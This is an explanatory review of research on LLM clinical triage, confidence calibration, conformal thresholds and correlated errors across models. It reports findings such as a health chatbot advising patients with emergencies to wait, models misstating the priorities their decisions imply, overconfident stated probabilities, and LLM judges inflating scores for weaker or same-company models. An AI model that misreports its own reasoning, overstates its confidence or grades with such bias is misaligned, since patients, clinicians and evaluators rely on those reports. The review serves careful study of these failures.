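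The two LLM judges disagreed on 11.5% of the replies. A physician on the team then reread a sample of difficult replies. On a second pass through the contested cases, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but the physician's own choice of care matched the answer key in fewer than half of those cases. Some of the measured error may therefore be disagreement between doctors. The three physicians in the original study agreed closely with one another, but they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled.

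### Looking for the format effect inside models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, first posted in May, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the format effect in the internal activity of three small open models (two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen3). They gave each model the same patient message with and without an instruction to pick a letter. The instruction lowered the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised the 12-billion-parameter version's from 71.7% to 81.7%. Qwen3 also did slightly better with letters, though that difference could be due to chance.

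The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats when they used activity from while the model was reading the case. When they used activity from just before the answer, they reached about 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.80 to 0.84 for the larger one and about 0.5 (chance) for Qwen3. The researchers conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear when the model selects an answer, rather than when it reads the case.

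This evidence is indirect. The models process text from left to right and the instruction came after the case, so their activity while reading the case had to be almost the same in both formats. The signal of urgency also weakened about as much before a free-text reply as before a letter, so the weakening alone cannot explain why the answers differed. Qwen3 still got 75% of the multiple-choice answers right, so it must have used information that the classifier did not pick up. Altering internal features linked to the format in the smaller Gemma changed at most 2 of its 60 answers.

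A simpler experiment explains more of that model's errors. In many of them, it chose B, a visit within weeks, when the right answer was C. Shuffling which letter stood for which level raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, almost as high as with free text, so the original layout of the options caused most of its penalty. Shuffling did not help the other two models, and none of the three is close in size to the models behind commercial chatbots.

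### Putting a price on a missed emergency

A chatbot can estimate a patient's risk correctly and still give bad advice if its threshold for recommending the emergency department is too high. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that this accounts for much of the original result. They describe a model's priorities by its cost ratio, c, the number of times worse it treats a missed emergency than an unnecessary referral.

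Set the cost of an unnecessary referral at 1 and the cost of a missed emergency at c, and suppose the patient has probability p of needing emergency care. A referral is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so referring has an expected cost of 1 − p. Not referring has an expected cost of p·c. Referring is the better choice when

1 − p < p·c, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + c).

The table applies this rule to a patient with a 30% chance of needing emergency care. Referring that patient has an expected cost of 0.70 at every cost ratio.

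| Cost ratio c | Refer above this probability | Expected cost of not referring at 30% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 0.15 | Do not refer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.30 | Do not refer |
| 5 | 16.7% | 1.50 | Refer |
| 10 | 9.1% | 3.00 | Refer |

Two doctors who agree on the 30% can therefore disagree on the advice without either making a medical error. The calculation is impossible without knowing how bad a false alarm and a miss would each be. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes exercises in which a model must recognise that a prompt has left out one or both of these values.

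Yamin and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University tested six models at three reasoning settings each. For every case, they asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a yes-or-no decision on going to the emergency department. They then calculated which cost ratio c best explained each model's decisions, given its own probabilities. For example, a model that refers patients at 15% but not at 10% behaves as if c were between about 5.7 and 9.

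When the prompt stated no priorities, the recovered ratios ranged from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies, and varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. Asking a model about its priorities is not a reliable substitute for this method. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, found that models often misstated the cost ratios that their decisions implied.

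ChatGPT Health, by contrast, seemed to err toward missing emergencies rather than raising false alarms. It caught 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of non-emergency patients to the emergency department. The other models compared caught 94% to 100% of emergencies by default, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yamin and colleagues could not recover ChatGPT Health's cost ratio directly because nobody has its own probability estimates. Instead, they compared its published decisions with probabilities from GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered it.

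They then told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. At 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely when they reasoned before answering. The Claude models moved in the right direction, but by less than the ratios implied. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed, so a clinic can't assume that a written instruction will work.

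Yamin and colleagues caution that priorities do not explain the whole gap. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health still caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, possibly because it did not apply one consistent cost ratio. The researchers also note that they could not reproduce the product, because OpenAI has not disclosed its full configuration and the tested version is no longer available.

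Lowering the threshold for referral usually catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. GPT-5-mini improved with no extra false alarms, which suggests that the instruction changed the model's priorities and also made its decisions more consistent with its own probabilities. However, the test set had so few distinct emergencies that this result could be a quirk of the cases chosen.

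The same shortage weakens the claim that the models already had the necessary medical ability. Four leading models ranked emergencies above other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, but the 64 emergencies in that analysis were again the asthma and ketoacidosis prompts. In a larger set of 1,248 cases, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94. That set counted many edge cases as emergencies, even though the physicians had accepted waiting a day or two.

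Most of the models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated. If a missed case is considered 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, a model should refer anyone with a risk above 9.1%. A model that reports 5% for patients whose true risk is 20% will keep them at home even though it is following the instruction. A hospital can partly correct for this by choosing the threshold from a sample of its own reviewed cases, but it would have to choose a new one when its patients or the model changed.

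### What each explanation predicts in real use

If ChatGPT Health lacked the clinical ability to recognise these emergencies, it would miss them however people phrased their questions. The misses would mostly involve patients who are getting worse but do not yet look like textbook cases. The contrast between asthma and the four textbook emergencies fits this prediction. However, the chatbot sometimes named ketoacidosis correctly and still advised waiting. In those cases it misjudged the urgency, which could be due to a gap in medical knowledge or to its priorities.

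Newer models still make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

If forcing the chatbot to answer with a letter were to blame, people who write to it in their own words would get safer advice than the original test suggests. The March asthma experiment supported that prediction, but the October replication did not. Evidence from psychiatry also counts against the idea that forced letters generally make models less cautious. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 15 chatbots had to choose among four similar levels for 112 vignettes. They under-triaged 5.5% of the emergencies,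 and in 97% of all their errors they rated the case too urgent.

Format still affects what a user receives. A free-text reply often gives a plan with conditions, such as going to hospital if the inhaler does not work within a certain time. The safety of that advice depends on whether the person can do the check, understands the result and acts on it. Experiments with real users measure this better than vignettes do.

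If unstated priorities were the cause, ChatGPT Health would recommend less urgent care in many kinds of borderline cases, and an update could make it more or less cautious without changing its medical knowledge. Its answers to edge cases are consistent with this explanation. When the physicians accepted either a visit within 48 hours or the emergency department, it chose the 48-hour visit 73% of the time. If the explanation is right, OpenAI might fix much of the problem with an instruction, but the number of additional false alarms would depend on who uses the product.

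Suppose an instruction raised the share of emergencies caught from 48% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. Emergencies made up 11% of the 576 cases in Yamin and colleagues' main analysis, so the change would add about 1.7 unnecessary referrals for each extra emergency caught. If only 1% of the people who describe symptoms to a chatbot need emergency care, it would add about 21. If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the change would be worth making in the test set but not among those users.

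Unstated priorities are the most convincing of the three explanations for ChatGPT Health's low referral rate, but they don't explain the whole gap, and some of the rest may reflect a lack of clinical ability. The case that the main cause was forcing the model to answer with a letter is weak now that its proponents' own replication has reversed. All three explanations rest on very few distinct emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a conversation in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. Running it on several dozen different emergencies, with and without stating how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, could show whether a model fails to recognise the danger or recognises it and still advises the patient to wait.

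## Experiments on whether confidence scores warn of errors

A model that misses some emergencies would do less harm if its confidence scores were lower when it was likely to be wrong, because a clinic could then pass those cases to a person. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the clinic sends the 200 answers with the lowest confidence to a nurse. If those 200 include 70 of the errors, the error rate among the other 800 falls to 3.75%. If the confidence scores are unrelated to accuracy, the 200 will include only about 20 errors, and the rate among the rest will stay at about 10%. The nurse will also get some of the referred cases wrong, especially if they are harder than average.

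### Four possible warning signals

The first signal comes from the model's own calculations. A language model gives a score to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For a multiple-choice question, software can take the scores ℓ of the answer letters and turn them into probabilities:

probability of option k = exp(ℓ_k) / sum of exp(ℓ_j) over all options j

Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 for four options give probabilities of 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. Outsiders often cannot get these scores for commercial models. The scores are also harder to interpret in free text, because a model can express the same answer in many ways and the probability is split among them.

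A user can also ask any chatbot to state its confidence as a number, but that number is generated text like the rest of the reply. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than these stated scores do.

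Repeated sampling gives a third signal. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers agree. Seven matching answers out of eight would count as 87.5% confidence, but generating eight answers takes eight times as much computation as generating one.

A developer can measure how far an input is from the training data. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and software compares this with the representations of training examples. A large distance suggests that the input is unusual, but it does not give the probability of an error.

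### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. They then average the gaps, giving bands with more answers more weight:

ECE = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures and then try to resolve them.

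| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Resolved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 points |

The weighted average is (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) / 87, or 51.3 points, which gives an ECE of 0.513. The model gave an average probability of 61.7% that it would resolve a conjecture, but it resolved nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Part of the gap arises because the model chose the problems itself and kept only those to which it gave at least a 50% chance, and estimates selected for being high tend to be too high.

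The estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, so a conjecture that the model resolved had about a 71% chance of ranking above one that it did not resolve. A model that gave every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have had an ECE of zero, but its estimates would not have helped anyone choose between them. A clinic deciding which answers to refer mainly needs a good ranking, since it can set the cut-off from its own records.

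ECE also depends on where researchers set the boundaries between confidence bands. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and Khaitan and colleagues' model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would have produced.

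### Confidence on ordinary questions

In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 LLMs. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of questions right. They were overconfident on difficult logic questions and underconfident on easier science and reading questions, a tendency also seen in people.

In part of the study, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then stated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Official life tables gave the true chance. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. Across all versions of the task, the expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.037 for five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 0.150 for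 six ordinary chat models.

Brier scores vary widely among newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who picks answers at random and always states 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was newer than several of the other models. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures do not measure calibration alone.

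Some of the questions were about facts unavailable to the models, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models mostly stated 25% confidence on these, which matches the chance of guessing correctly. Their confidence scores can therefore identify at least some questions that they cannot answer.

Earlier research found that post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, can worsen calibration. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites work by He and colleagues (2023) and Leng and colleagues (2025), which found that chat models were often more overconfident than their pretrained versions and that training on human preferences could inflate stated confidence. GPT-5 has been through post-training, but it had an ECE of only 0.040 on ordinary medical questions in the experiment described next.

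### Confidence when the conditions change

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They then replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which they counted as correct. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Right, original questions | Average confidence | ECE | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Average confidence | ECE |
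|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 0.040 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 0.119 | 38.2% | 86.3% | 0.486 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 0.171 | 15.6% | 97.0% | 0.814 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 0.489 | 23.8% | 99.8% | 0.760 |

GPT-5's confidence fell by 12 points, while its accuracy fell by 64. Its lower confidence would still have helped somewhat, because it gave a wrong answer with confidence above 80% on 18.6% of the altered questions, compared with 82.8% for Llama. A clinic that referred every answer below 80% would have caught most of GPT-5's errors, but it would probably also have referred many correct answers to ordinary questions, since GPT-5's average confidence on those was only 81%.

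The size of the failure depends partly on the wording of the new option. The questions still contained enough information to work out the answer, but that answer was missing from the list. A model that knew it might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option, so "none of the above" would have been a fairer choice.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy barely changed, because the questions were the same, and confidence barely changed either. They interpret the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but a model that had lowered its confidence a lot would often have been less well calibrated.

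Changing the language had a smaller effect. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set up confidence scores on mathematics problems in some languages and tested them in others. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.14 for token probabilities and 0.08 for a method based on agreement between answers.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite images. Some had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and the others on ordinary photographs. They trained a simple classifier on each model's output and then added simulated cloud and other disturbances to the test images. On two datasets where every model received the same colour images, the satellite models' expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.023 on clear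 images to 0.44 under heavy cloud. For the models pretrained on ordinary photographs, it rose from 0.024 to 0.25. Pretraining on satellite or aerial images therefore did not protect against overconfidence.

Standard corrections did not solve the problem. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one number, which the developer chooses on held-out data so that confidence matches accuracy there. Dividing by 2 would turn the 81% in the earlier example into 55%. A number that suits clear images is too small for cloudy ones. Combining several classifiers did not help enough either. A third method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

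Lehmann and colleagues also let the models abstain when their confidence was low. Under the heaviest cloud, the models still answered for nearly every image, which would have left almost none to refer to an analyst. The average accuracy of these answers was 15%.

These were image models with simple classifiers, so the figures do not predict how a chatbot would behave. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models and more pretraining data tend to improve accuracy and calibration on out-of-distribution data. But the tendency Michael and colleagues measured makes some overconfidence likely after a shift. If unfamiliar cases are harder and confidence falls more slowly than accuracy, the gap between them will grow.

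### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Repeated sampling cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often this happens by sampling eight answers to each question from models of about 8 billion parameters. On MedQA, the medical licensing questions, all eight answers agreed for 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models would probably make fewer such errors, but Kelly and colleagues still found some when they asked leading models easy questions several times. Agreement between different models can also give false reassurance if they make the same mistakes.

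Wang and colleagues tried to identify wrong unanimous answers by searching for documents that contradicted each answer and then asking the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. A change was therefore a warning sign, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

They combined this test with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another. The combined rule answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions, with an error rate of 9.0%, and left the rest for a clinician. The clinician would review about 333 of the 746 questions to catch about 63 of the 100 errors, or roughly five reviews per error. That much reviewing may be worthwhile for a prescription, but probably not for a general question about diet.

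### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold on held-out data so that errors stay below a chosen rate. In one version, the developer collects cases with known answers that were not used in training. For each possible threshold, the developer counts how many cases have confidence above it and how many of those the model got wrong. A statistical formula then gives an upper limit for the true error rate, allowing for the size of the sample and the number of thresholds tried. The developer uses the lowest threshold whose upper limit is within the chosen rate, and sends cases with confidence below it elsewhere.

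The method needs no assumption about how the model works or how its scores are distributed. It does assume that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This is true of independent draws from one unchanging population, but may not be true when the new cases come from a different hospital or season. The guarantee holds on average over many cases, not for any individual patient.

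Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, used confidence scores to decide when a compressed LLM could stand in for the full version. They tested 11 models on 2,500 decisions about whether to accept or reject a piece of information extracted from a patient's case summary. They used the compressed model's decision if the gap between its scores for "accept" and "reject" was large enough, and the full model's decision otherwise. They counted an error whenever the compressed model disagreed with its full version, which could itself be wrong. No clinician judged the decisions or received the uncertain ones.

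With a target of 5%, disagreement was at most 3.9% for any model on new cases like the old ones. Lazem and Teahan then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the base rate by varying the share of "reject" decisions from 5% to 50%. At every share they tried, at least one of the 11 models exceeded the target, and the highest disagreement ranged from 5.7% to 9.5% depending on the share.

A single threshold can fail in this way because it controls only the average. Suppose the two versions disagree on 2% of accepted items and 17% of rejected ones. If rejections make up 7% of decisions, overall disagreement is about 3%. If they make up half, overall disagreement rises to 9.5%, although the model has not changed. OpenBioLLM-70B had a similar imbalance, with 17.4% disagreement among its rejections.

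The remedy was to set separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject", after which the highest disagreement among the models was between 2.7% and 3.9% across the same range of shares. For Qwen2.5-72B, 517 "accept" decisions in the held-out data cleared the threshold, and 11 of them (2.1%) disagreed with the full model. The upper limit was 4.9%, just within the target.

Separate thresholds require enough examples of each kind of decision. BioMistral-7B rejected only four items in the held-out data. Even with no disagreements among those four, the upper limit on the disagreement rate would have been 82%, so the full model had to handle all of BioMistral-7B's rejections. Under the study's settings, a class needs at least 135 held-out cases with no disagreements to meet a 5% target. A hospital that wanted the same control over a rare diagnosis might take years to collect that many.

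A hospital could also use clinicians' judgments as the correct answers and refer uncertain cases to a clinician, though Lazem and Teahan did not test this. The guarantee would then cover errors as judged by those clinicians, which matter more to patients than disagreements between two versions of a model.

Their remedy works only if the cases within each class stay the same. If the rejected items become harder to judge, the thresholds may fail. When the mix of inputs changes, a developer can sometimes give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, this requires that each input still has the same right answer and that the old data include the new kinds of case. Reweighting clear satellite images, for example, cannot make up for having no cloudy ones.

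### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A developer can also look for unfamiliar cases directly. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, did this for a satellite-image model that maps burned land, floods and landslides. Their system combines three kinds of signal:

- how unusual the place is compared with the pretraining data, based on features such as elevation and land cover
- how far the model's representation of the image is from the groups its pretraining images form
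- how much several versions of the final mapping model disagree

A small decision tree uses these signals to accept a map or flag it for a human analyst. The tree has at most three levels, so the analyst can see why it flagged a map.

The mapping model failed on 33% of the burned-land scenes. When the system kept only the half it ranked as most reliable, the failure rate was 9.0%, compared with 13.7% for the best single signal. In the test set of 263 scenes, analysts would have reviewed about 132 scenes and found about 75 failures, and about 12 failures would have gone unflagged.

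Combining the signals helped much less on the other tasks. With half of the scenes kept, the failure rate for floods was 10.7%, against 10.8% for the best single signal. For landslides, the combined signals gave 42.5% and the best single signal gave 41.2%. Disagreement between versions of the mapping model was the most consistently useful signal. Leaving out the geographical features sometimes helped the system spot failures, though these features help an analyst understand the failures. An earlier abstract of *SHRUG-FM* reported that failures were concentrated in low-lying areas and large river basins, probably because the pretraining data included too few of them.

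Models sometimes get unfamiliar inputs right and familiar ones wrong. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) therefore try to measure reliability itself in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*. Their method, developed at MIT, compares how several models represent the same input. The numbers in these representations cannot be compared directly, because each model arranges them differently. MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* gives the example of models that place images on a sphere, where one might put cats near the South Pole and another might put them in the northern hemisphere.

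Park and colleagues estimate how reliable the representation of an image is by comparing its neighbours across several models. They take a set of reference images, find the ones closest to the new image in each model, and count how many the models have in common. If a photograph of a cat has mostly the same neighbours in every model, its representation is probably reliable. In their experiments, this score was consistently higher for inputs on which classifiers using the representations did well, while scores from other methods were sometimes lower for these inputs.

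The original version required several separately trained models, which takes a lot of computation. The newer version makes slightly different copies of one model by adding random noise to its parameters. Neither version is practical for a clinic that uses a commercial chatbot, because the clinic usually cannot see the model's representations or parameters. SHRUG-FM also needs information about the pretraining data, which many developers do not release. If every copy has learned the same mistake, they may agree on the wrong neighbours.

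Lehmann and colleagues found another problem with distance-based methods. Cloud changed the representations in satellite-pretrained models less than in the general models, but destroyed just as much of the information needed for the task. A distance-based detector could therefore fail to flag a cloudy image that the model could no longer classify.

### When the right answer itself changes

None of these signals can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose a health agency halves the recommended dose of a drug, and a doctor asks a model the same question before and after the change. Unless someone updates the model or adds the new guidance to the prompt, its token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement across samples will stay the same, as will the question's distance from familiar data. If the model gave the correct dose with 95% confidence before the change,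 it will still give that dose with 95% confidence afterwards, even though the dose is now wrong.

A conformal threshold also fails because the developer set it using the old answers. Using separate thresholds for each class or giving some old cases more weight does not help. The developer needs new cases with up-to-date answers.

Referring only low-confidence cases to a person can hide high-confidence errors. Suppose a new guideline makes 5% of a model's high-confidence answers wrong. A clinic that reviews only low-confidence answers will find none of these errors. If an expert also checks 100 high-confidence answers at random, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one error, but the expert will recognise it only if they know the new guideline.

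## Studies of many models at once: shared errors and repeated rejection

A clinic that cannot rely on a model's confidence scores could use a second model to check its answers. A person rejected by one employer's model can apply to another employer. Both remedies depend on the models making different mistakes. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar mistakes. The main worry is systemic exclusion, in which every decision-maker a person applies to rejects them. Most of the research is about hiring.

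### How a more accurate ranking can produce worse hires

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) introduced the standard model. Two firms each want to hire one person. Each can either rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

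This simplified example has one strong candidate and two ordinary ones. A firm's own evaluator ranks the strong candidate first 60% of the time and last otherwise. The vendor's ranking puts the strong candidate first 80% of the time and last otherwise. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
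| Firm uses its own evaluator | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each has a 40% chance of getting the strong candidate, compared with 42% if both had kept their own evaluators. With separate evaluators, the second firm can correct the first firm's mistake, so both miss the strong candidate only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). With the shared ranking, both firms rely on the same evaluation, so they both miss the candidate whenever it is wrong, which is 20% of the time.

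In this example, the problem arises only if the shared ranking is right between 75% and 84% of the time. Both firms gain by sharing a ranking that is more accurate than this, and they would not both choose one that is less accurate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the same thing can happen under several standard models of ranking errors, but the losses they calculated were small. In one case with two firms, the total quality of the hires was about 4% lower. In a case with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under another common model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking made no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

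The model also assumes that separate evaluators make independent errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that human recruiters share biases too. For example, they tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. If recruiters already make many of the same mistakes, replacing them with one algorithm loses less diversity than the model implies.

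### How often different LLMs give the same wrong answer

Firms could use LLMs from different companies, but this helps only if those LLMs make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford and one by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

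| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (HELM) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

They counted only shared errors because overall agreement rises with accuracy. Suppose two models make independent errors on questions with four options. If each is right 50% of the time, they agree on about 33% of all questions. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on about 81%, because both are usually right. On questions both get wrong, they agree a third of the time in either case.

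More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the Stanford questions, the regression results imply that if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their rate of agreement when both were wrong would be about 13 percentage points higher. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

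Some of this agreement may come from how the tests are written. The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be picked, but question writers usually include one or two that are nearly right, and better models may be more likely to pick those. When the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the correct answer would also be counted as sharing an error. Neither explanation easily accounts for a pair that agrees 99.9% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not measure how much the errors of today's leading models overlap.

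### Using one model to check another

Shared errors make a second model less useful as a checker. Suppose one model gets 100 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and a second model gets 50 of those 100 wrong too. If a person reviews every disagreement, errors go unnoticed only where both models chose the same wrong answer. About 17 would go unnoticed if the second model chose its wrong answers at random, and 30 if the models matched at the Stanford average of 60%. Two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong, which would leave about 49 errors unnoticed.

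How often both models are wrong on the same question also matters. If the second model also had a 10% error rate and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would be wrong on about 10 of the 100, and about three errors would go unnoticed. Agreement between models, like agreement among repeated samples from one model, is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks.

Developers also use LLMs instead of answer keys to grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that these judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. This overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judges understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. An LLM judge is therefore least reliable for testing a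 model better than itself, which developers of new models often need to do.

A panel of AI judges from several companies, like the one in the *Nature Medicine* comparison of clinical tools, reduces bias towards one company but cannot remove errors that all the judges share. Kim and colleagues recommend using some questions with known answers to correct each judge's assessment of each model. A human reviewer may miss different errors than the AI judges do, but helps only if they check the output.

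### The arithmetic of systemic exclusion

Suppose 20 firms rank applicants independently and each interviews the top quarter. An applicant has a 75% chance of being rejected by each firm, so the chance of being rejected by all 20 is 0.75^20, or 0.3%. Kim and colleagues compared this with a simulation in which 20 LLMs ranked 60 real résumés for the same job.

| How the 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants whom no firm interviews |
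|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen LLM | About 20% |
| All with the same LLM | 75% |

The last figure follows from the set-up, because every firm then interviews the same quarter of applicants. The middle figure is about what five or six independent firms would produce (0.75^5 is 24% and 0.75^6 is 18%), so the 20 LLMs gave applicants only about that many separate chances. Exclusion was somewhat higher when each firm used the latest model from one of five companies than when LLMs were chosen at random, but still far below the figure for a single shared model.

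The 0.3% is not a target, however, because a high exclusion rate can come from good judgment as well as from shared mistakes. Firms that could perfectly identify the best 15 of the 60 applicants would all interview those 15, and 75% of applicants would again get no interviews. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to know why the models agree.

### Agreement on qualifications and shared bias

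Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate the two causes. They tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Each prompt described a vacancy and two applicants with the same occupation, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers picked one applicant at random and varied that person's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age, producing eight versions of each case. With 760 cases and 20 runs of every version, each model made 121,600 choices.

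An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had favoured one of the two applicants at random, the rate would have been about 1%. The 17.3% is not comparable with the 20% in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, where an applicant had to miss the top quarter at every firm to count as excluded.

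To measure agreement on qualifications, Bone and colleagues averaged each applicant's results over the eight versions, which cancels out the effects of name and age. The average correlation between models on this measure rose by 0.377 after post-training. They also measured how much changing the name or graduation year shifted each model's choices, and the correlation between models on that measure rose by only 0.092. Most of the rise in exclusion therefore came from models agreeing about the rest of the profile.

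That agreement probably reflects applicants' qualifications, at least in part. After post-training, the match between an applicant's job titles, degree and skills and those in the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%. But the match measures similarity of wording, and nobody knows which applicants would have done the job better. The models could all give too much or too little weight to the same skills, and this method would count that as agreement on qualifications.

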